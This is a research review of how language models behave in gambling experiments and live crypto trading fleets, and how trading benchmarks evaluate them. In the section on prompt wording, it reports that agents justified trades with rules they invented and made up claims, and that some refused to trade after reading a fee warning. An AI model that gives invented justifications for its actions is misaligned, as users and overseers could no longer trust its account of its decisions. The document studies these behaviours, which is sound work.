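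In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. A $10 bet returned $9 on average, so the best policy was to stop immediately. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the rest the model chose bets from $5 to $100. The researchers also tested every combination of five optional additions to the prompt, such as stating the odds or asking the model to set itself a target. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 resulting conditions, for a total of 19,200 games.

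| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing its bets | Average loss when choosing its bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets. But bankruptcy is a poor measure of the house-money effect, because a model can lose its $100 on one large bet without having won anything first, while a model betting $10 at a time would need a long run of losses. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

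### Bigger bets from a bigger balance

A bettor who always stakes 10% of their money will bet more after every win and less after every loss, even though their appetite for risk hasn't changed. With $100, they bet $10. If they win and are paid $30, they have $120 and next bet $12. If they lose, they have $90 and next bet $9.

The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper reported that the four models it covered raised their bets 14.5% to 22% of the time after wins and 7% to 10% of the time after losses. If those were raises in dollars, they are not evidence of a house-money effect, because a bettor who always stakes 10% of their balance also bets more dollars after every win and never after a loss.

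The stake divided by the balance is a better measure, because it stays at 10% for this bettor. Keeping it steady also follows from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of a bankroll to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability *p* and otherwise loses it, that share is 2*p* − 1, which is 10% at *p* = 55%, whether the bettor is ahead or behind. For Lee and colleagues' slot machine, the share is negative, which means not betting at all.

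The current version of the paper reports the stake as a share of the balance. When models chose their own bets, that share rose by an average of 28% after one win and 58% after one loss. A 28% rise would take a stake from 10% of the balance to 12.8%.

Both figures overstate the change, because the researchers counted every fall as zero. For example, a model could choose at random each round whether to stake 10% or 20% of its balance. A quarter of the time, the share staked would go from 10% to 20%, a rise of 100%. The rest of the time it would stay the same or fall, which counts as zero. The average would be a 25% rise after both wins and losses, even though the results have no effect on how much the model stakes.

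Lee and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the figure for losses. The share of its balance that a model bets can rise just because the balance has shrunk. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from betting 30% of its balance to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. If it repeats the bet after a win, the share falls, and the fall counts as zero. The published averages are therefore consistent with a house-money effect, a break-even effect or neither. An average that included the falls would be more informative, and others could calculate it from the data the researchers have released.

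Even then, every game started with $100, so a model with $140 is always ahead, and the effect of its wealth can't be separated from the effect of its winnings. The data do allow a narrower comparison between bets made at the same balance after a win and after a loss. For example, a model can reach $110 by winning a $10 bet from $90 or by losing one from $120, and any difference in its next bet would be due to how it got there.

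### Carrying on after a loss

The evidence is stronger that models get into trouble after losing. Lee and colleagues had Llama play the slot machine under four rules, each giving it one more freedom than the last.

| Rule | Bet again after a first loss | Average bet | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet | 18% | $68 | 2% |
| Llama picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 45% | $37 | 5% |
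| Llama picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 100% | $31 | 85% |
| The same, with bets of up to $100 | 100% | $31 | 80% |

Llama went bankrupt most often under the rules that produced the smallest bets, because it kept playing for about 15 rounds instead of one or two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, but bet size may explain part of it. After losing a fixed $70 bet, Llama has $30 left and can only bet all of it, so stopping is an easier choice than when it can bet $5.

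Profit targets can also raise the stakes after a loss. On this machine a winning bet adds twice the stake to the balance, so a model with $100 and a target of $200 can reach it by winning one $50 bet. If it first wins $20, it needs to bet only $40, a third of its balance. If it first loses $20, it needs to bet $60, three-quarters of its balance. A model that bets this way becomes more cautious after a gain, the opposite of the house-money effect.

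In a second game, models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles that each lost 10% on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while asking it to maximise its reward made no difference. The effect of setting a target ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to almost nothing for Gemma.

The models also raised their targets during 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright. A model that raises its target whenever it wins may keep risking its gains to reach the new one. In one game, GPT-4o mini had turned $100 into $200 and wrote that it would aim for at least $500. Lee and colleagues give this as an example of house-money thinking, and it is plausible. Their other two examples are weaker because those models had $80 and $100, so they had no winnings to gamble with.

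Telling models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best reduced bankruptcies. When the models chose their own bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%. Llama's fell from 82% to 47%, which is still high despite the instruction.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the source of these bets inside Llama and Gemma. They recorded the models' internal activity in rounds where the bet was large relative to the balance, then subtracted the activity recorded in cautious rounds. Adding this difference back during play made both models bet more. Removing it from Llama cut its average stake from 21% of the balance to 16%. Adding a different internal signal that predicted risky betting did not change the bets, so a signal that helps developers detect risky play might be useless for preventing it. In Gemma, adding the first signal raised bets somewhat more after losses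 than after wins.

### Rich, middle-income and poor gamblers

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 one of three identities: a rich gambler with $10,000, a middle-income one with $500 or a poor one with $50. The model could play up to 50 rounds on one of three slot machines, which paid double the stake on a win. One paid out 50% of the time, another 35%, and the third became more likely to pay after each loss. The model was not told the odds.

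The rich gambler stopped after about one round on average, the middle-income gambler after eight and the poor gambler after 37. Following instructions would explain much of the difference, because the poor gambler's prompt told it to take calculated risks and the rich gambler's prompt told it to avoid unnecessary ones. Dubedy interprets the result as prospect theory, with the poor gambler taking risks because it sees itself as being in a position of loss, but the poor gambler hadn't lost anything when it started.

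The middle-income gambler came closest to showing a house-money effect, betting about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses. Dubedy suggests this is due to the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a winning streak will continue. Betting a constant share of one's money would explain the difference just as well. Someone who starts with $500 and always bets 5% of what they have will bet $27.56 after two wins and $22.56 after two losses. That 22% gap is slightly larger than the 20% gap Dubedy found.

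Betting more after wins could also be sensible here, because the model wasn't given the odds and a run of wins is some evidence that a machine has good odds. The poor gambler, which took the most risk overall, hardly changed its bets after winning or losing streaks.

### Gains on paper

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how earlier results affect risk-taking. Each prompt described a gain, a loss or an even result, either still on paper or already settled. The model then chose its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and the riskiness of the slot machine, from 1 to 5. The experiment produced more than 54,000 responses.

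After paper gains, the models chose riskier machines but wagered less than they did after breaking even. The choice of machine looks like a house-money effect, whereas the smaller wagers suggest the opposite. A smaller bet on a riskier machine might leave the total risk unchanged. Betting a constant share of their money doesn't explain the smaller wagers, because a model that always bet 10% would have wagered more after a gain.

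The models also reacted to losses differently from people. Imas found that people take less risk after settling a loss, but the models wagered more after a large settled loss than after a small one. The wagers were imaginary, and the estimates pool several models that may have behaved differently from one another. Still, the results suggest that even if a model reacts to past gains, it may not react as a person would.

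In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, internal activity clearly differed between paper and settled results, but strengthening that difference did not reliably change the model's bets.

### Reasoning models and weaker loss aversion

Most of the models in these gambling studies are fairly old, and many answer without working through the problem first. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models ignore whether a gamble is described in terms of gains or losses. They also compared the models with 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 or more with the choices that would earn the most on average. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The researchers deliberately picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the highest average payoff.

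Conversational models resembled people only weakly, though, and changing the wording or the order of the options affected them far more than it affected the human participants.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, which is closer to what a trading agent sees. The conversational models' choices changed greatly, while those of the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. This suggests that reasoning models may be less easily swayed by a run of past results. But the experiment did not test for a house-money effect, because the listed payoffs were not the model's own winnings and each choice was separate.

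A study of newer models gives another reason to expect winning to have a weak effect on risk-taking. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Five, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it paid less. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion, compared with about 2 for people.

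In the version of prospect theory described earlier, winnings make people bolder by suspending their loss aversion. But someone who weighs losses only 1.1 times as much as gains values the same even bet of winning $12 or losing $10 at half of 12 minus half of 11, or +0.5, and accepts it with or without earlier winnings. A model with so little loss aversion should therefore take little or no extra risk after winning. Marks and Vollberg did not vary what the models had won or lost beforehand, so this prediction still needs a test.

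When the models rated one outcome at a time, most rated a gain as feeling stronger than a loss of the same size, which is the reverse of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared when they made choices. An agent's remarks about how it feels to be ahead are therefore weak evidence of how it will bet.

Betting records can be misleading too. In *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models manage a bankroll for betting on football, nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but many then bet flat amounts or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function but never used it because it kept making formatting errors. Its run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. It was about 16% ahead of its £100,000 starting bankroll at the time, so the bet could be mistaken for an extreme house-money effect.

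### Same money, different history

A decisive test would give an agent the same money and the same odds every time, and change only how the account got there. It could use three versions of an account that has placed ten even-money bets of $500 each:

| Version | Deposit | Earlier bets | Balance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | $8,000 | 7 won, 3 lost | $10,000 |
| Even | $10,000 | 5 won, 5 lost | $10,000 |
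| Behind | $12,000 | 3 won, 7 lost | $10,000 |

The agent then decides how much of its $10,000 to stake on a new bet with a 55% chance of doubling the stake. The Kelly criterion gives a stake of $1,000 in all three versions. An agent with a house-money effect will stake more when it is ahead than when it is even, and one with a break-even effect will stake more when it is behind. An agent that stakes $5,000 in all three versions is reckless but shows neither effect.

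The agent should be told that the earlier bets were coin tosses, because otherwise it could reasonably take a good record as a sign of skill. Half of the runs in each version should end on a win and half on a loss, to separate the effect of the overall record from that of the most recent bet. If an agent's stake typically varies by five percentage points of its balance from run to run, 400 runs of each version would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the difference between two versions.

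The same approach can separate paper gains from settled ones. Suppose two tax-free accounts hold the same fund, which has risen by 25%. One has held it throughout, while the other has just sold it and bought it back at the same price, without fees. Both accounts now have the same holdings, but only the second has settled its gain.

A test with real market positions would also have to measure volatility and leverage, because positions that use the same share of the balance can carry very different risks. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), for example, describes two fleets of live agents in which a slider fixed the leverage while volatility varied by a factor of 5.7.

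Researchers should run the test without a profit target first, because the wording of a target can create the effect. If the user asks for a balance of $12,000, all three accounts have the same distance to go. If the user asks for a 20% return on the deposit, the account that is ahead has already passed its target of $9,600, while the one that is behind is $4,400 short. An agent that bets more in the losing account may only be doing what the user asked.

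## When an agent trades badly, is the cause the model, its software or its user?

In one of the largest live records of LLM trading agents, users' settings and the software around the model clearly affected how the agents traded. The model's own effect is harder to judge because nearly all the agents ran on models from one family. The record comes from two fleets of agents run in 2026 by a company called the DX Research Group (DXRG), which described the first fleet in April and both in September.

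### Memecoins and perpetual futures

The first fleet traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies with no business or income behind them, so their prices depend mostly on how much attention they attract. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 days in February and March, when agents managed 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real ether, a major cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, the software prompted each agent to buy, sell or do nothing. Every agent used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

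Users could write a strategy in plain language and set five sliders from 1 to 5 for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could not pick trades themselves. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a coin cost about 4.5% of the money. The contest started with 12 coins and periodically eliminated the smallest, compensating its holders with the leading coin.

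Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the September paper, gives a median return of 0.492, which appears to mean that the typical account ended with about half of what its owner had put in. Yet users together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Both figures can be right if some accounts gained what others lost, or if larger accounts did better than smaller ones.

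The second fleet traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June to August. These are leveraged bets on a coin's price, the same kind as in Alpha Arena's first season. The exchange closes ("liquidates") a position shortly before its losses use up the trader's stake. At five times leverage, a price move of nearly 20% against the trader triggers liquidation. Buyers and sellers also make regular "funding" payments to each other, which keep the contract's price close to the coin's.

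Users created between 500 and 599 of these agents, depending on how the researchers count, and roughly 100 were active at a time. Most traded a pretend $10,000 at live prices. The paper mentions only 19 users, including six who had real money at stake, so hundreds of agents may reflect the choices of a small group of people.

### Worse than people, or just a bad week

DXRG compared the second fleet with traders on Hyperliquid, where *Public Trader Identity* (2026) notes that all trading activity is public. These are the results up to 15 August:

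| | DXRG's agents | Hyperliquid traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit (four days) | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time held (four days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Trades that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Accounts ahead (one week) | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |

The nine-point gap in winning trades could be chance. If the 353 trades were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. But agents that trade the same coins on the same days tend to win and lose together, and DXRG's researchers found that ignoring this makes their margins about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this would widen the margin to about 13 points.

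Chance is less likely to explain the gap in how many accounts were ahead, but the agents' preference for betting on a rise could explain some of it. If prices fell that week, a fleet with 78% of its trades betting on a rise would do badly however well it chose its coins.

The people in the comparison may not be typical either. DXRG took 1,961 accounts worth between $1,000 and $100,000 from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, but the weekly figure includes 4,828 accounts. The leaderboard can also be misleading. Protos' *Hyperliquid leaderboards confuse traders as HYPE hits all-time high* reports that it once showed a profit of more than $400 million for someone who had not traded during the 30 days it covered. The accounts are pseudonymous, so some of these retail traders could be programs.

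A minimum balance can also exclude the traders who lost the most. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, followed 10,395 of the leaderboard's larger accounts for 11 months. A quarter of them blew up, meaning they fell by more than 70%, mainly through trading losses, and did not soon recover. Peng selected accounts by their past peak balance, because selecting by current balance would have excluded people who had already lost their money. If DXRG applied its $1,000 minimum to current balances, its human sample leaves out such people.

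### Mistakes that users can pass on

A user who would overtrade or take too much risk can make an agent do the same through its settings. In the first fleet, agents traded on 2.8% of calls at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest, or about 8 and 48 trades a day for an agent called every five minutes. The trade-size slider had an even larger effect, raising the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

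In the second fleet, each step on the risk slider added 0.425 to an agent's leverage. Moving it from 1 to 5 would add only 1.7, a modest change given the median leverage of 5. Users had more direct control when they named a leverage figure in their written strategy, which the agents followed closely (rank correlation 0.84).

That result is hard to reconcile with the September paper's main claim, that the operating layer determines behaviour more than the strategy text does. In the second fleet, the text also often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more than their settings allowed for. In the first fleet, agents mostly followed the slider, though those on the lowest activity setting whose owners had written insistent strategies traded on 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the others. A user who sets trading to "low" therefore needs to know whether the software enforces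 that setting or treats it as a suggestion.

Neither users nor agents adjusted leverage for risk. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had moved from hour to hour over the previous day.

| Volatility group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Typical hourly gain or loss on the stake | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
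| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | 3.5% | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | 4.7% | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | 6.1% | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | 8.8% | 4.3% | −0.98% |

An agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5x to about 0.9x to take the same risk per dollar staked in the most volatile group of coins as in the least volatile. Instead, the agents tended to open larger positions in the more volatile coins. Liquidation usually did not ruin an account, because each position had its own stake. For example, a $5,000 position at 5x leverage put $1,000 of a $10,000 account at risk.

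Liquidations made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends with the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of positions but suffered 62% of liquidations. By those figures, about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents on lower frequency settings was liquidated. Users chose these settings themselves, so the slider may not be the whole cause, but a broker could easily spot this combination before an agent places its first trade.

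The researchers also report that these settings affected the size of an agent's positions more than any other factor they measured, including its recent profits and losses. This is some evidence from live trading against a large house-money effect, but they give no estimate of that effect.

Specific instructions were associated with better results. In the first fleet, users who gave conditions for selling or asked for particular changes to the settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 users who set up their agents through the sliders and strategy form without using the chat, 41% made a profit. Careful users may have chosen better strategies, so these results don't prove that specific instructions cause profits.

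### A list of three and a sentence about fees

The best causal evidence in the September paper concerns a list shown to agents in the second fleet: the three coins that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these coins, about five times the share expected from random choice. That alone does not prove that the list influenced them, since they might have chosen coins making large moves anyway.

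The list showed agents the third-biggest riser but not the fourth. The two coins are usually much alike, but agents opened 290 positions in the third and 160 in the fourth. After adjusting for agents' declining interest in lower-ranked coins, being on the list made a coin 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.06). The developer's decision to show three coins instead of four therefore changed what hundreds of accounts bought.

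Barton and colleagues found similarly large effects from wording when they tested the first fleet's prompt before launch. When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their written reasoning. Moving it to the first paragraph raised that to 74%, and some agents then refused to trade because they read about the cost before they read about the market. When the prompt gave the fee next to the coins' typical daily moves of 10–50%, fees were the main reason for under 10% of decisions to do nothing, down from 32.5%.

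This shows that a fee warning can affect how agents reason, but the best amount of warning is a matter of judgement. The fee included a 2% platform charge, or about $400,000 on the contest's $20 million of trading. If the operator received that money, it had a financial reason to prefer agents that traded.

Numbers in the prompt also caused trouble. To slow agents down, one test version told them roughly how often to do nothing at each activity setting. They treated these figures as targets, and agents on the highest setting traded less (8.3% of calls) than those on the middle one (10.7%). In other tests, agents justified 57% of their sales with rules they had made up, such as "Rule A". Telling them that past decisions were not precedents, and forbidding invented rules, cut this to 3%. The problem returned to some extent with real money, with invented claims in 13.3% of trades early in the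 contest and 6.1% three weeks later, according to the September paper.

An agent can also keep following an old instruction because it is still in the agent's memory. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. If the user had looked only at the trades, they might have blamed the model for poor judgement.

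### Crowding into FEET

On 1 March, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not talk to one another, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agent saw. Sales could set off more sales too. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. In the largest case, 438 sales of POOPCOIN came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

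Shared software is enough to explain much of the similarity between the agents' portfolios, although private investors also crowd into whatever catches their attention. All the agents used the same model and prompt template, and they had only a dozen coins to choose from. Their portfolios grew more alike during the contest, as one would expect when the organisers kept removing coins.

Agents in both fleets tended to buy after prices had risen. In the second fleet, price moves of more than 0.75% within an hour, in the direction of the agent's trade, were about 2.5 times as common just before agents opened positions as they were overall. The price had typically moved 1.4% in the trade's direction over the four hours before it, then moved 0.07% against it over the next four, which could be chance. In the first fleet, each extra percentage point of earlier rise was associated with a return about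 0.04 points lower. Chasing rises therefore cost little by itself, but the agents were paying fees for trades that gave them no advantage.

Garcia's simulated agents, by contrast, bought less of a share when it suddenly attracted attention. DXRG's software showed its agents the biggest risers, and many users asked for trend-following strategies, so the difference may not come from the models.

### Gains that turned into losses

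The second fleet's exits look poor when judged only by how much of each gain the fleet kept. Of its 6,400 closed positions, 43.2% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening. Of those, 49.3% closed at a loss and only 13.3% kept at least half of their best gain.

Much of this could happen by luck. In the fourth volatility group, the typical hourly move of 0.94% implies a typical daily move of about 4.6% (0.94% × √24). If rises and falls were equally likely, a position would touch a 3% gain at some point in the day about 51% of the time, which is twice its chance of being at least 3% up when the day ends. The same calculation for all six groups gives an average of 42%, close to the 43.2% that DXRG found. The agents' positions reached a 3% gain about as often as random ones would, so these gains don't show that the agents chose well and then wasted those choices.

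Some of the gains may also have come after the agents had closed their trades. Half of the agents' trades in the August comparison lasted about two hours or less. An agent that sold at a loss after two hours could have missed a rise later the same day, which the 24-hour measure seems to count.

DXRG's figure compares the final price with the best price of the day, which nobody could know until the day was over. It does not show the classic disposition effect of selling winners and keeping losers. If an agent buys at $100, holds while the price reaches $103 and then sells at $99, it has failed to take a gain and then realised a loss. That sale raises the proportion of losses realised (PLR), so it counts as evidence against a disposition effect.

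The September paper does not report the proportion of gains realised (PGR) or the proportion of losses realised (PLR) for either fleet. Of the 908 accounts that bought on launch day, 82 still held the coin when the researchers checked, and 89% of those 82 had a loss. This could reflect a tendency to keep losers, but a fall in the coin's price would also have left almost anyone still holding it with a loss.

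Even a clear disposition effect in the first fleet would be hard to attribute to the model. The fleet's prompt showed each coin's average purchase price and unrealised profit, and allowed agents to sell only for a specific reason, such as reaching a profit target or a loss limit.

### Automatic exits

Attaching two automatic orders to each new position would have improved the second fleet's results. A stop order closes the position if the price moves 2% against the agent, and a target order closes it after a 4% gain. A coin bought at $100 would be sold at $98 or $104. These orders would have added an average of 39 basis points per position (95% confidence interval 21 to 57), or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

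About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Excluding liquidations, the gain was still 17 basis points. But none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable. The simulated accounts also filled every order at the market price, whereas a real stop set at $98 can sell for less when the price is falling fast.

The rule would probably lower the agents' win rate. If a price moves at random, it reaches −2% before +4% two-thirds of the time, so only a third of positions would close at a profit. Each winning position gains twice as much as a losing one loses, so the average return before fees is zero. This is another reason to be cautious about the 41% and 50% figures in the comparison with people.

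Prompting agents to consider the risk of liquidation did not help. One version of the prompt required them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, before they traded. They did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably did not cause this difference, since agents may have been more likely to do the calculation when planning a risky trade. Like the GPT models in Zheng's experiment, the agents did not make better decisions when their reasoning included the right number.

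Peng's results also support using an automatic limit rather than watching for warning signs. Among 2,477 Hyperliquid accounts that blew up, only 9% showed riskier behaviour before their value began to fall, and 69% showed no gradual change. In most cases, a simple limit on losses would have acted at least as early as watching for warning signs. But an automatic limit depends on working software. In one 48-hour period, DXRG's agents opened 35 positions, and a fault left 24 of them without their protective orders.

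### How much of the loss was overtrading?

Between 8 June and 26 July, the second fleet lost $217,000, about a third of it to fees. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000. The agents paid 5.5 basis points per order, so they must have traded around $125 million to run up $69,000 in fees.

The share would have been higher with real money, because the simulated accounts paid no funding fees and always traded at the quoted price. An extra 5 basis points per order would have raised trading costs by about $63,000.

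As with Gemini in Alpha Arena, the fleet lost more to bad bets than to fees. Making fewer trades at the same leverage would have left it exposed to the liquidations that accounted for most of its gross losses.

Longer trades did do better, with positions held for at least a day earning 0.23% and those held for under an hour losing 0.15%. This doesn't prove that holding positions longer improves returns, since an agent may keep a position longer because it is doing well, and funding payments could have reduced the gains on long positions.

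Fees seem to explain even less of the first fleet's losses, although they were much higher per trade. A 2.3% fee on $20 million of trading comes to about $460,000. DXRG announced early in the contest that users had already deposited $6.1 million, so fees were less than 8% of deposits. They cannot explain why a typical account lost half its money, unless they fell very unevenly across accounts.

### Does the model matter?

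DXRG concludes that the software matters more than the model, but it builds the software and so has an interest in that conclusion. Its researchers do report heavy losses and withdraw three of their own earlier findings, which makes them more credible. The larger problem is that the model hardly varied. Every agent in the first fleet used the same one, and in July, 86 of the second fleet's 91 active agents used Qwen3.7 Plus.

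The researchers compared three models directly by replaying 416 situations from the second fleet. The models made decisions of almost identical quality, but all three picked coins no better than chance, so this result shows only that none had an advantage. They differed more in consistency. When the test required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeats in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models changed theirs in 90–95%. A replay also can't show how a model would manage an account for weeks.

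In another DXRG test, one bias did seem to come from the models. Across 18,560 model calls, DXRG swapped the coins' names, using 383 in total, but kept the market data the same. Models chose coins named after animals more often, even when their written explanations cited only market data. Barton and colleagues report similar patterns in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, so switching to another company's model might not remove the bias.

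The strongest independent evidence that the model matters comes from HKU Business School, whose foreign-exchange test gave ten models the same tools, leverage settings and $100,000. Qwen did best, gaining 9.9%, and DeepSeek came last, 25 percentage points behind. Each model had only one account, so luck could explain much of that gap. Luck is less likely to explain the differences in behaviour. Grok made only about 200 trades while the busiest models made 1,000 or more, GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, and Gemini and DeepSeek used relatively high leverage. The models had no set strategy to follow, so their own tendencies could affect their trading more than in DXRG's fleets, where users had made many of the choices.

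A contest run by the cryptocurrency exchange Aster produced the opposite result to DXRG's comparison with people. According to ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament*, 70 people and 30 specially trained agents each received $10,000. Aster (2026) announced that the people lost 32.2% overall and the agents 4.5%, and that 43% of the people and none of the agents were liquidated. The people had reason to gamble because they were competing for first place with money the organiser had given them, and one of them did win. The agents' survival is still evidence that LLMs can trade without reckless leverage, though it comes from Aster's press release about its own event.

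Sometimes it isn't clear that a model made the trades. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent cryptocurrency projects that advertise AI investing. Only three actively traded pooled money, and even where the trades were public, the researchers could not confirm that an agent had placed them without human help. One development team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

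Good results can be just as hard to attribute. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that a paper-trading account for their LLM trading system gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. During that time, the account ran on the system's rule-based fallbacks instead of the language model.

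## What do trading benchmarks measure, and can they detect these mistakes?

A trading benchmark gives several models the same market and task, then scores the results. Most benchmarks rank models by return, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* notes that the returns often cover only hours or days. A model that overtrades can top such a ranking if its trades happen to make money.

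### Backtests and live tests

The oldest method is the backtest, which replays past prices and lets a model trade at those prices. Two well-known early systems are FinMem (2023), an agent with several layers of memory, and TradingAgents (2024), in which models play the roles of analyst, trader and risk manager. Their original tests were small. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists five stocks over six months for FinMem and three stocks over three months for TradingAgents.

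InvestorBench later added cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that its main tasks use different periods for different assets. A model that does better with shares than with bitcoin may simply have been tested on shares during an easier period.

FinMem trades each stock separately, which makes the usual test for the disposition effect useless. The test compares the proportion of gains realised (PGR) with the proportion of losses realised (PLR), and both are 100% when an agent sells its only holding, even if it tends to sell winners sooner than losers.

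Backtests also let models trade in years covered by their training data. StockBench tries to avoid this by testing models on months after their training ended, mainly March to June 2025. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4, and most did no better than a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts.

Live tests have the advantage that nobody knows the prices in advance. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days on live prices with simulated money. It left out fees and spreads, so it can't show what overtrading costs. Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five models and had them trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. Both rank models by return. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) notes a drawback of live tests: each day happens only once, so next year's models can't be tested live on the same days as this year's.

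### Hiding the names and dates

KTD-Fin, a trading benchmark that uses large Chinese shares, disguises its data to limit what models can recall from memory. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced company names and dates with codes in the prompt and in everything the tools returned. When they asked ten models to identify the disguised shares and dates, the best model got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time.

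Ten models then traded the disguised market from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus came first with a gain of 85.3%, and Kimi K2.6 came last with a loss of 24.2%. KTD-Fin also reports turnover, and the four models that traded most finished in the last four places.

| Model | Annual turnover | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | +61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | +58.8% |
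| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73 | +1.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85 | −24.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | −3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 101 | +8.3% |

Buying cost 0.05% and selling 0.15%, so if a turnover of 101 means that Gemini traded 101 times its account's value in a year, its trading costs that year were about 10% of that value. Costs were only part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues split each return into the parts due to the market, to general styles such as buying recent winners, and to the particular shares chosen. By their measure, the choice of shares lowered Gemini's return by 38.5 percentage points and Kimi's by 77.8, and these figures seem to leave out trading costs.

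But high turnover doesn't prove overtrading. DoubleEnsemble, a conventional machine-learning model in the same benchmark, had almost the same turnover as DeepSeek and gained 73.7%.

KTD-Fin's ten measures don't include the proportion of gains realised (PGR) or the proportion of losses realised (PLR). In two of the sales that Zhu and colleagues print, the agent gives a large unrealised loss as a reason for selling, which is the opposite of the disposition effect. Two examples are too few to establish a habit, but researchers could use the benchmark's records to check for one.

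### Recording each decision

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays the American market in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Once a week, a model chooses up to ten of 56 large companies to hold. Wang collected 91 runs of six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None had a statistically significant alpha, meaning a return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explains.

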